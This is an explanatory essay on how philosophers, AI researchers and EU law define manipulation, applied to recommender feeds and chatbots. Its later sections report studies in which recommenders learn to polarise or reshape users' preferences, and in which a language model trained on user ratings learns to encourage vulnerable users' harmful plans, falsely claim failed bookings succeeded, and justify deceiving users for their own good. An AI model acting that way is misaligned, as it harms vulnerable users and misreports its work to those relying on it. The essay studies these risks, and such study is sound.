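Not all pressure is manipulative. A woman who tells her brother that she will stop lending him money if he keeps gambling makes gambling more costly for him, but few people would call her manipulative. In 1978, Joel Rudinow counted pressure as manipulation only if the influencer aims it at a weakness that they think will leave the target unable to resist. In his example, a wife starts to seduce her husband on his way to a poker game so that he will stay home. He accuses her of manipulating him, and she admits it at once. Rudinow's restriction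 would exclude the sister, unless she knows that her brother can't bear to lose her approval and is using that weakness.

### Interfering with someone's response to reasons

Other philosophers agree that manipulation is hostile to reason but don't think it has to bypass reason. Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the target's rationality remains intact. Massimo Renzo (2025) defines it as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons, in order to make her fall short, either by failing to do what she has reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason.

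The second possibility matters for well-meant manipulation. The heart patient has an excellent reason to take his medicine, but he takes it because the nurse flirted with him. Renzo can therefore say she manipulated him without claiming she harmed him. Renzo can also explain why Iago needs Othello to think. Othello helps to ruin himself by reasoning intelligently from the evidence Iago planted.

Whether the seller manipulated the uninformed buyer under this definition depends on what counts as a reason. She had good reason to buy the car given what she believed, but not given that it was under recall. If reasons depend on a person's beliefs, the seller did nothing to impair her response to them. His conduct therefore counts as manipulation under the definition only if reasons depend on the facts, or if responding to reasons includes trying to learn the facts.

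It is also unclear whether moral reasons count. If they do, the adviser who talked about votes may have interfered with the president's response to the moral case against invading, which would turn Barnhill's example of plain advice into a case of manipulation. If only self-interested reasons count, it would be hard to say that anyone had manipulated a generous person out of giving to charity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the approach is hard to evaluate until its defenders say which reasons they mean.

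### Looking for what trickery and pressure share

Several philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which is the simplest way to cover both the dishonest seller and the sulking friend. This definition doesn't explain why people use one word for both.

Noggle tries to solve this with his *Mistake Account*, set out in a 2025 book. He argues that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery leads her to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state. Pressure leads her to act *akratically*, or against her own better judgement, as the guilt-tripped friend does.

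The account is less convincing where giving in is sensible. If Carola thinks eating a bad lunch is better than risking Mark's safety, she follows her better judgement when she eats it. The same may be true of the patient who takes a drug to stay on good terms with her doctor. Noggle could say that Mark coerced Carola, but the disappointed doctor doesn't seem to coerce the patient. Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia.

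Klenk defines manipulation by what manipulators fail to do. On his account, a manipulator chooses a method because it will get the other person to think, feel or act as he wants, and not because it will reveal reasons to her. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares this to Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of "bullshit". Unlike a liar, who tries to say something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Manipulators are similarly careless about whether the other person sees reasons. Even Iago, who plans meticulously, is careless in this sense, because he cares whether Othello sees a reason only insofar as seeing it makes Othello behave as planned.

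This definition covers trickery, pressure and the insincere politician. It also covers well-meant nudges, such as a school cafeteria manager putting salad where children will pick it up. He wants the children to eat salad and isn't concerned with whether its position gives them a reason to, though he doesn't want them to reason badly.

But Klenk's definition may be too broad. Suppose a charity tests two fundraising letters, one with accurate figures on what donations achieve and the other with a sad photograph. It sends the letter with the figures because that one raises more money. By Klenk's definition, the charity manipulates its donors, although a scrupulous charity might have sent the same letter.

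Klenk distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated. He proposes that someone's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Othello's wife had been unfaithful, his belief would have been true, but he could still complain about how Iago led him to it. This distinction lets us criticise the charity's attitude without calling the donors victims. It also means we need a theory of injustice to identify the victims.

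Cohen thinks the search for a common factor is a mistake. He argues that manipulation is a *cluster concept*, which means that cases belong to it by resembling clear examples and that no set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient. What holds the cluster together is a metaphor, that of operating a person like a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen lists several features that make the metaphor more or less apt:

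- the influencer intends to work on the person in this mechanical way;
- he gets into her head;
- he exploits her psychological vulnerabilities;
- the influence isn't transparent;
- it has effects she doesn't want;
- it differs from what people would expect in the situation.

The guilt trip is transparent but exploits a vulnerability, while the seller's silence is opaque but may exploit only ordinary trust. Both resemble clear cases of manipulation to some degree, and no sharp cutoff separates cases that resemble them from cases that don't.

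Felicia Ackerman reached a similar view in 1995, after finding counterexamples to one definition after another. She listed sixteen features linked to manipulation, such as shrewdness and pressure, and suggested that nobody can say exactly which combinations are enough to make something manipulative. Barnhill has her own definition, but jokes that she would adopt Ackerman's view if her audience raised enough counterexamples.

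The disagreements among proposed definitions are some evidence for Cohen's view. Noggle counts lying as manipulation and Barnhill doesn't, while Susser and his co-authors exclude open guilt trips, which almost everyone else includes. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add that philosophers mostly test definitions against their own intuitions, which may be peculiar to people from rich, educated, Western societies. But a concept can be useful without exact boundaries, just as geologists can study mountains without an exact definition of a mountain.

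A cluster concept makes moral judgement more complicated. Jongepier and Klenk point out that if manipulative acts have no feature in common, no single moral reason counts against all of them. Cohen accepts something close to this and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because he includes acts like calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier. A chatbot designer may find it more useful to ask whether the chatbot exploits loneliness, and whether that is wrong, than whether to call the result "manipulation". Barnhill recommends much the same approach for applied ethics in later work.

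Noggle and Cohen are still arguing, and each has a new paper listed in the Journal of Practical Ethics' *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026). One defends the Mistake Account, and the other is about manipulation's basic moral status.

### Verdicts on the six cases

The table applies the accounts that give reasonably definite answers. "Unclear" means the answer depends on details the case doesn't specify or on how one reads the account.

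| Account | News reader | Therapy patient | Steered viewer | Uninformed buyer | Aspiring runner | Guilt-tripped friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Most people's verdict* | No | No | Yes, though disputed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Literal bypassing of reason | No | Perhaps | Unclear | No | Perhaps | No |
| Hidden influence | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Falling short of ideals (Noggle 1996) | No | No | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
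| Pressure | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Interference with reasons (Renzo) | No | No | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistake Account (Noggle 2025) | No | No | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | Depends on the editor | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

Noggle's two accounts and Renzo's match ordinary judgement in five cases, and only the case of the steered viewer is unclear. They do much better than either baseline and about as well as the test of informed reflection, but unlike that test, they don't rely on the person's own sense of what counts as manipulation. The hidden-influence account also gets five cases right, but it fails on the guilt-tripped friend and would fail in the same way on nagging and peer pressure.

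The clearest advantage of these accounts is that they distinguish the news reader from the neighbour, even though both changed their minds by the same amount. True and relevant reports brought her belief closer to the facts, so she wasn't manipulated, however much her belief changed. The neighbour was manipulated because someone tricked him with forged reports. Noggle's ideals also cover true stories that mislead. For example, talking about real plane crashes draws a nervous passenger's attention to something that barely matters to her decision.

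The case of the uninformed buyer is also straightforward now. Werner says that a manipulator may sometimes just hold a lever steady, and here the seller deliberately kept the buyer believing, falsely, that the car is safe.

The steered viewer remains difficult partly because nobody intended to change her tastes, and Noggle and Renzo both require an intention. But even a deliberate change might not count as manipulation on their accounts, because liking football isn't a mistake and violates no obvious ideal for desires. If the feed kept her watching when she believed she should be asleep, the Mistake Account could treat her staying up as akrasia. That objection would apply to her late nights, not to her new taste for football.

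Klenk's account handles the viewer's case easily, because the feed selects clips for their effect on her. It is less secure in the cases where the baselines also failed, since the coach and the therapist choose their methods largely because those methods work. Klenk could answer that both methods reveal reasons, because the patient sees during exposure that the dogs don't hurt him and the runner discovers what is enjoyable about running. An editor who prints true reports about the minister only to sell papers is harder to excuse on this account, although his readers learn as much as they would if he wanted to inform them.

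These accounts give better results, but applying them requires deciding which reasons are good and which emotions are fitting. Barnhill's two guilt cases differ only in whether Janice's guilt is appropriate, so people who disagree about that will disagree about whether her father manipulated her. Barnhill likewise explains arguments over "manipulative" films as disagreements about how sad the audience should feel.

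This is also a problem for anyone who measures manipulation by counting techniques. The researchers at Google DeepMind counted appeals to fear as one of their manipulative cues. On Noggle's account, frightening someone about a real and serious danger isn't manipulative, so a count needs to separate warranted fears from unwarranted ones. Separating them requires a standard, and philosophers disagree about whose standard it should be.

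### Whose ideals count

In 1996 Noggle considered whether the ideals should be objective, the recipient's or the influencer's. He doubted that there is an objective standard for emotions, since reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. If the recipient's ideals counted, an influencer who didn't know those ideals could never tell whether he was manipulating her. So Noggle chose the influencer's ideals for the recipient, and pointed out that lying is similar, since a liar says what he himself believes is false.

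This gives a fair result for sincere people who are wrong. Suppose the man on the conspiracy forum passes its theories on to his sister because he believes them and thinks she needs to know. He misleads her, but it seems harsh to call him a manipulator. On a purely objective account, such as Jason Hanna's, he might be one. Werner thinks it equally odd that someone could manipulate another person by moving her towards a state that both of them consider ideal after careful thought.

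However, Werner shows that the influencer's standard excuses some terrible people. He imagines a racist school principal who speaks to a student from an oppressed group with elaborate condescension. The principal wants her to feel afraid and stop thinking for herself, and he sincerely believes this is the ideal state for someone like her. Since he is moving her towards his ideal, he isn't manipulating her by this standard. Another of Werner's characters, Egon, believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve him. By the same standard, he can deceive and frighten everyone he meets without manipulating anyone, as long as he acts on this belief.

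Egon is an extreme case, but many people have a slightly self-serving idea of what is good for others. The more self-serving their idea is, the less often they count as manipulators by this standard, though one would expect the opposite. Noggle seems to accept a mild version of this result. He says that people with an inflated sense of their own importance don't act manipulatively when they sulk for attention, if they really believe they are entitled to it. By that reasoning, the guilt-tripped friend may not have been manipulated either, if the person guilt-tripping her sincerely thinks that anyone who misses the party ought to feel terrible.

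The standard also counts some decent behaviour as manipulation. One day the principal slips into professional habits and treats the student helpfully and respectfully. In his own view he is leading her astray, so by this standard he is now manipulating her. Werner considers cases like this the strongest evidence against the account, and they are hard to explain away. Noggle might reply that the kindness was a lapse, so the principal didn't intend to lead her astray. But Werner stipulates that the principal acts knowingly in at least some versions of the story, as when Egon is painfully aware that his honesty doesn't serve his goals.

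Noggle conceded in 1996 that outsiders would find it hard to tell when someone acts manipulatively, and he hoped that people would examine their own intentions instead. Werner doubts that the account can guide this self-examination. Suppose the host of the party wants to avoid manipulating her studious friend and asks what would be ideal for her friend to do. She could imagine being in her friend's place but keeping her own love of parties, and conclude that her friend should come, but this leaves out what matters to the friend. Or she could imagine having her friend's priorities too, and conclude that her friend should study, but this replaces the influencer's ideals with the recipient's. The account gives the host no way to choose between the two.

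In 2018 Noggle suggested using the influencer's ideals to judge individuals and objective ideals to settle policy questions, such as whether doctors should use nudges. Werner worries that "manipulation" would then mean two unconnected things. Barnhill combines the manipulator's ideals with the target's actual self-interest, so her standard doesn't depend on the manipulator's ideals alone.

The recipient's own ideals are no better as the only standard. A person whose upbringing left her submissive or guilt-ridden may think she deserves every reproach, so someone who exploits this doesn't move her away from her ideals. For beliefs about facts, it seems reasonable to combine an objective standard with a condition about what the influencer knew or should have known. The seller fails both tests, because the recall was real and he knew about it. For guilt, anger and tastes, there may be no standard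 that both sides would accept.

### Worse than what?

Several process accounts contain a comparison, even though they were supposed to avoid baselines. Hanna describes manipulation, or at least certain types of it, as non-rational influence that affects deliberation "for the worse". In Werner's restatement of Noggle, the target's attitudes conform less closely to the ideals than they otherwise would. This is a counterfactual baseline, but it compares how well someone thinks, regardless of what she ends up thinking.

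This definition shares some faults with the earlier ones. It still doesn't count the seller as manipulative if his manager would have shredded the recall notice anyway. Comparing the buyer with her starting state doesn't help, because her belief was already false.

Exaggeration is also a difficult case. Suppose forecasters say there is a 60 per cent chance that a man's house will flood, but he thinks it is 10 per cent. His sister knows the forecast but tells him it is 90 per cent so that he will leave, and he believes her. His estimate was 50 points too low and is now 30 points too high, so it is more accurate than it was before and than it would have been if she had said nothing. Yet she deliberately misled him, and exaggeration is on the list of Irving's tactics.

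We could compare people directly with the ideal and ignore how they would otherwise have been. The sister then counts as a manipulator, because she knowingly left her brother with a false belief. But so does a teacher who knowingly leaves ten-year-olds short of the truth by telling them that atoms are like tiny solar systems, even though most people would say that she taught them something.

An honest attempt at the same influence may be a better comparison, because it gives the expected answer in all three cases. If the sister had reported the forecast accurately, her brother's estimate would have been right. If the seller had passed on the recall notice, the buyer would have known about it, whatever the manager would have done. If the host had said that she would love her friend to come, the friend would probably have stayed in and studied.

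Like the default actions in theories of harm, this comparison depends on a view about what people owe each other. To excuse the stranger at the garage, for example, we have to say that he owed the buyer nothing, or that staying out of a conversation isn't influence.

Klenk's account defines manipulation only by why the influencer chose a particular method, so we can call the seller manipulative without asking what the buyer would otherwise have learned. But when a program selects the clips, it isn't obvious whose choice of method we should examine.

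## Defining manipulation by the influencer's incentives and intentions

The seller kept the uninformed buyer ignorant because her ignorance would get him a sale. Some definitions count influence as manipulation when the influencer changes a person's mind, or keeps it as it is, as a means to an end of his own. On this view, a feed that shifts a viewer's tastes because easily pleased viewers click more is manipulative, even if her new tastes are harmless and involve no mistake.

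An "end of his own" has to mean whatever the influencer is trying to achieve, selfish or not, because a nurse who flirts with a patient until he takes his medicine manipulates him even though she wants him to get better. For a computer system, the obvious candidate for this end is the score its developers train it to raise.

Like Klenk's account, this approach counts the seller as a manipulator regardless of what the buyer would otherwise have learned, but it requires evidence about the seller's reasons.

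### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In their 2023 survey, Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation by AI systems vary:

- *Incentive*: a system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward the system receives in training.
- *Intent*: a system intends to do something if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how doing it affects some objective.
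- *Covertness*: the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- *Harm*: whether the influence leaves her worse off, which again requires a baseline.

Incentive and intent both concern the influencer, and a system can have one without the other. A recommender may have an incentive to make its users more predictable but too little data to learn how. Conversely, a system with random initial settings could, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, behave exactly like a skilled manipulator without having any incentive to.

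Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition, and they see problems with both including and excluding intent. Systems that learn by trial and error sometimes try actions at random. If one of these actions is covert, harmful and well rewarded, it counts as manipulation under a definition without intent, even though the system did it by chance. But a definition that requires intent is hard to apply without an agreed way to measure intent.

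Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation by people must be intentional. Susser and his co-authors count hidden influence as manipulation only if it is intentional. Marcia Baron thinks a person can manipulate without being aware of any intention to do so, as long as he aims at some result and is reckless about how he gets it.

### A definition for language models

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, proposed a definition that avoids intent. A language model's communication is manipulative if a human registers something from the model and responds in a way that benefits it, for at least one of three reasons:

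- the communication bypassed her rational deliberation;
- she has adopted a faulty mental state;
- she is under pressure, because the model will impose a cost on her if she doesn't do what it says.

These are the main process accounts (bypassing reason, trickery and pressure) joined by "or". The new condition is that the model benefits, which Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring by the model's objective, for example as a higher reward. They include it to separate manipulation from error. If a model's false statement doesn't raise its score, developers should treat it as a mistake, which needs a different remedy. They also note that developers often know a model's objective, whereas it isn't always clear what counts as a benefit to a human manipulator.

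But the objective doesn't explain everything a model does. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models can learn manipulation by imitating their training data. Suppose a developer trains a model only to predict the next word of internet text, and it threatens a user because people in that text threaten each other. The user's reaction has no effect on the model's score, so by this definition the threat is an error, though it would feel like manipulation to her.

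The definition is also so broad that it can include graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, a joke that depends on a brief false belief, and a novel with a plot twist. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this but would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it benefits the human. This breadth makes sense for a monitoring list, where false alarms are tolerable, but it is a drawback in a definition.

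The definition also doesn't settle whether the steered viewer was manipulated. The feed benefits from her new taste for football, but we would still have to show that the taste is faulty or that the feed bypassed her reasoning. A definition that counted her as manipulated would have to give more weight to the feed's incentive to change her.

### Tracing an incentive through a person's preferences

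Researchers analyse such incentives with *causal influence diagrams*. These contain decisions, scores (called utilities), and other variables that may matter, with arrows from causes to effects. A very simple diagram of a recommender has one of each:

what the feed shows → what the viewer prefers → clicks

A system has a *control incentive* over a variable if it can score better by changing that variable. According to *Agent Incentives* (2021), a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the score. Here the path runs through the viewer's preferences, so the feed may have an incentive to change them.

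Whether the system has an incentive to change her tastes depends on her click rates and on how many weeks of clicks it counts. Suppose the feed shows her one clip a week for three weeks. At first she clicks on 60 per cent of documentaries and 20 per cent of football clips, but once she has seen one football clip, she clicks on 90 per cent of them. Showing only documentaries yields 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 clicks on average, while showing only football yields 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2. A system that maximises total clicks over three weeks will therefore do best by changing her tastes. Over two weeks, showing only documentaries yields more clicks than showing only football, 1.2 compared with 1.1.

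The system doesn't need any concept of her preferences to do this. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes two hypothetical students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Preferences therefore affect clicks even if the system stores nothing about them, and a system that learns by trial and error can discover that some sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks later.

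Kasirzadeh and Evans call this danger *user tampering*. A recommender can learn user tampering if influencing a user's preferences or opinions would raise its expected reward. The recommender *exploits* user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This counterfactual test concerns what the system would have done, so nobody has to work out what the user would have come to like.

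They also ran a simulation in which a recommender offered users 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side would make partisan users keener on articles from their own side.

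With left-wing users, the recommender learned to test their reactions first, then mostly show them right-wing articles they rarely clicked on, and spend roughly the second half of the run on left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more. It used the same strategy with right-wing users, but swapped the left-wing and right-wing articles. It mostly gave the centrist user, whose preferences it couldn't shift, what that user already liked.

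A cruder recommender, which chose at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar number of clicks. So the system learned to polarise people even though there was little to gain. This is decent evidence that a standard learning algorithm can find such a strategy when one exists, but not that real feeds use one, because the researchers built the polarising effect into a very simple simulation.

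The incentive can also arise where nobody is looking for it, in the process that selects among systems. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated news recommenders that learned only to predict each user's next click. In some runs, they repeatedly replaced the worst 20 per cent of the recommenders with copies of the best. Users' interests changed faster and further in those runs, because this selection favoured recommenders whose users had become easier to predict. The difference appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time.

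Each of these programs optimized only for the next click, so any optimization toward changing the users came from the selection process. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a company's engineers could similarly select for long-term manipulation without knowing it, by keeping whichever version of a feed earns the most. For the steered viewer, we may therefore have to examine both how the feed chooses clips and how the company chooses between versions of the feed.

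### Scoring a system as if it could not change people

If the path through preferences is the problem, developers could train a system as though that path didn't exist. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to do this in three steps.

1. Mark part of the world as *delicate*. It should be hard to say what a good outcome for this part would be, and easy to do damage by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example.
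2. Choose a default action, and estimate how the delicate part would develop if the system took it.
3. Score every possible action as if the delicate part had developed that way, while letting the action affect everything else as normal.

If a is an action, ā is the default action, and Z is the viewer's preferences, the usual score and the new one are, in simplified form:

usual score = E[R(a, Z under a)]

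path-specific score = E[R(a, Z under ā)]

R is the reward and E is an average over chance. In the three-week example, suppose the default is that her tastes stay as they are. Showing documentaries still scores 1.8. Showing football in the first week and documentaries afterwards scores 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.4, and showing only football scores 0.6, because the new taste no longer counts. The system therefore does best by showing her documentaries.

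Unlike a penalty on change, a path-specific score gives the system no reason to keep her tastes as they are. If her new colleagues get her into football, the system can start from her new tastes and show her football. But it also has no reason to introduce her to things that take time to appreciate, such as classical music.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a man is standing on it, and the robot can push him into a river. An ordinary system pushes him in and collects the 10 points. The researchers mark the man's position as delicate and score every action as if he stayed on the path. The short path then counts as permanently blocked, so the robot takes the long one.

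They also tested a robot that acts at random 10 per cent of the time and so sometimes pushes the man in by accident. With him out of the way, it takes the short path, which raises its average reward to 1.43. If we subtract 11 points for each push, the penalty the designers would ideally have imposed, the average is 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary system. Farquhar and colleagues think it is often right for a system to adapt to changes in this way. In a feed, though, this means the system will cater to a viewer who has become an extremist by accident.

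For a more realistic test, they used a version of Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They marked users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty to the service, since earning loyalty with good recommendations seems fair. They tried three defaults: interests stay fixed, interests develop as they would under random recommendations, or each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly stronger. Over 100 runs, all three slowed the change in users' interests by similar amounts, with the random default slowing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

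### Changing people without aiming to

Users' interests still changed under all three defaults. In the simulation, people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows each user the same topics more often. A system with no incentive to change users' interests can therefore still change them as a side effect.

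The method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but not if you fumble with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people are used to being pulled in many directions. But they also describe a user who is most interested in content that happens to be radicalising. A feed optimised only to interest him would radicalise him as thoroughly as one optimised to radicalise him. They say stability seems hard to prove and that several earlier methods relied on it without acknowledging this.

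This is awkward for a definition based on incentives. Two viewers could see the same clips in the same order and end up with the same new tastes, yet only one would count as manipulated, because only her feed had an incentive to change her tastes. That may be acceptable, just as being pushed differs from being knocked over by someone who wasn't looking. But if the second company knows what its feed does to people and keeps running it, the company is better described as reckless, by Baron's standard, than as innocent.

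Somebody also has to choose the default, which raises the same problems as deciding what "without the system" means. Even with an agreed default, experiments usually can't measure these path-specific effects over more than one step, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions about how people change. *Agent Incentives* describes an older remedy, in which developers build a model of the user's original tastes, freeze it, and reward the system for the clicks the frozen model predicts. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that if a user later develops an interest in politics on his own, the system will still not take it into account.

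*Discovering Agents* (2022) examines a recommender that might nudge people towards extreme views and concludes that incentives can't always be read reliably from a diagram. On one plausible interpretation, the recommender adapts to how people respond to its influence, so it influences them in a goal-directed way. A similar problem could undermine the frozen model. If developers built it from the clicks of people whom earlier feeds had already changed, its predictions could reward the same kind of influence, even though no arrow in the diagram runs through the present user's tastes.

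### The mathematics tutor

Some systems are useful only because they aim to change people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn as much as possible. Its reward depends on what students come to believe, so it has a control incentive over their beliefs, and removing that incentive would make it useless. If manipulation meant changing people's beliefs to earn more reward, this program would be a clear case of it.

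The same problem arises with the therapist and the coach. Suppose a gym pays the coach a bonus for every client who is still running after a year. The runner's new enthusiasm is now a means to the coach's bonus, but if the coach would have trained the runner in exactly the same way without the bonus, it is hard to believe that the bonus makes the training manipulative.

Farquhar and colleagues' first step suggests a reply. They want to remove incentives only over things for which it is hard to say what a good outcome would be. For arithmetic it is easy, so a student's beliefs about fractions needn't count as delicate, while her political beliefs should. This seems a sensible way to divide the cases, but it separates the tutor from the manipulator by a judgement about which changes are good, or safe to aim for, rather than by the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding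 what is delicate is a complicated ethical question. The reply also doesn't help the coach, who is excused because the runner asked, since there is no correct amount to like running.

One could accept the strict result and call all intentional influence manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues attribute this view to Krueger and colleagues and to Kasirzadeh and Evans, but it doesn't fit Krueger and colleagues well. They write that the shifts an algorithm causes are "not inherently bad", citing a warning system that makes drivers avoid collisions. They also don't want to prevent changes in preference that result from good arguments or evidence. They would often rather remove a system's incentive to change people than give it an incentive to keep them the same, which is a design proposal and not a definition of manipulation.

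The strict view can be attributed more accurately to Kasirzadeh and Evans. The 2023 version of their paper defines user tampering without requiring harm, so the definition would include a recommender that aimed to make people better informed. But they are defining a risk in media recommenders that seek engagement, and few of these aim to teach as a mathematics tutor does. The strict view is defensible as a rule for news feeds, because we seldom trust a company to decide which opinions its users should have. But it is too broad to be a general definition of manipulation, since it would include teaching, therapy and honest argument.

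### Language models trained to please their users

Companies can train chatbots on users' ratings, which are free and plentiful. This rewards whatever gets a thumbs-up, including influencing the person who gives it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how this affects a model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to be safe, and used other language models to simulate the users and their ratings. They trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

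The 128,000 opening prompts covered four kinds of conversation, and the model learned something different in each:

| Conversation | What the user wants | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful plan, such as taking drugs | To encourage the plan |
| Booking | A ticket, though the booking tool fails out of sight | To say the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
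| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | An answer to a loaded question | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy conversations, the researchers next made only some users reward bad advice. Even when these were just 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else proper advice. In one version, the descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints. The model trained with 2 per cent of these users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

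The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in safety data reduced the harm in the therapy conversations only a little, even when it made up three quarters of the training material. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking conversations, this stopped the lying, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

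The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setup unrealistic because users who chose the harmful action then had a good experience and rated the model more highly. The experiment therefore can't establish how common such behaviour is in real chatbots, but it shows that a developer who only wants satisfied users can end up with a model that identifies vulnerable people and treats them worse.

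Measures of change in beliefs and preferences may miss the encouragement in the therapy conversation, because the user already wants to take drugs. Kenton and colleagues' definition clearly covers the false booking, since the user acquires a false belief and the model gets a better rating. It covers the encouragement only if the encouragement bypasses the user's reason or exploits a fault in his thinking, which seems likely for someone who depends on the chatbot.

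### Evidence of intent in a language model

It is harder to say whether the trained model intended any of this. Williams and colleagues had a version of it write out its reasoning before replying in the therapy conversations. The model almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and quite often it expressed a willingness to manipulate or deceive him for his own good. It rarely stated openly harmful motives.

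Taken at face value, this would be intentional manipulation by a paternalist. But earlier research found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its answer. The researchers suspect something like motivated reasoning, in which the model rationalizes whatever training rewarded, sometimes by misreading the facts about the user. This also makes the influencer's own ideals a poor standard, because a model judged by what it describes as best for the user would almost always be found innocent.

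An alternative is to look at behaviour. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by a system's reasons for choosing what to do, and researchers can test this definition behaviourally in language models. *Discovering Agents* relies on a similar idea. According to Carroll and colleagues, it counts a system as an agent if the system would adapt its behaviour when its actions affected the world differently.

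This test is familiar when applied to people. The seller would presumably have passed on the recall notice if recalls made buyers more eager to buy, which suggests he hid it to get the sale. But the therapist would also change methods if exposure stopped working. So evidence of intent can show that someone is aiming at an effect, but not that the aim is manipulative.

The chatbot that treats 2 per cent of users differently passes a weak version of the test, since its behaviour varies with what each kind of user rewards. But it may just have learned a habit of encouraging people who sound a certain way. A better experiment would tell the trained model that a particular vulnerable user gives a thumbs-down to anyone who encourages him. If it then gave him proper advice, that would be some evidence that it had been aiming at his approval, whereas habit would be the better explanation if it kept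 encouraging him.

The vulnerable user gets the same bad advice whether or not the chatbot intends to manipulate them. Carroll and colleagues insist that attributing intent to a system doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility for making it safe. A company that had seen results like these and still trained its chatbot on raw user approval would be at least reckless, whatever we decided about the chatbot's intentions.

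## Definitions in law and in AI developers' policies

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, whether or not anyone meant them to manipulate. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) uses a counterfactual baseline, since it applies only if a system causes people to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken". How much their views have changed since they first used the system is at most evidence that it caused such a decision.

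Other legal usage is closer to a standard based on the person's starting state. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, writes that manipulation in law may mean inducing someone to do something they did not originally intend, such as trading a stock because its price is artificially high. This standard can give a different result from one based on what the person would otherwise have done. For example, a driver plans to buy winter tyres, and would drop the plan when the forecast turns mild, but a shop's chatbot invents a coming snowstorm and he buys them. He originally intended to buy the tyres, but would not have bought them without the false warning.

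### Which techniques count

The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025), splits the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- a company markets, supplies or uses an AI system;
- the system deploys a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique;
- the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to;
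- the distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique to the distortion and the distortion to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this as a fifth condition. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high.

The condition about techniques concerns how people are influenced, so it protects honest information however much it changes their minds. A program that accurately summarised the reports about the lying minister would not be banned even if every reader stopped trusting him.

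The Act doesn't define "subliminal". The Commission includes familiar examples, such as an image that flashes by too quickly to notice, but a technique can also count if people remain unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions or on how they form values and opinions. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, had recommended very similar wording, which they took from other researchers. Read literally, the Commission's wording could cover most recommendation feeds, since hardly anyone knows how a feed chooses what to show. Separating banned systems from ordinary ones therefore depends mostly on the other conditions.

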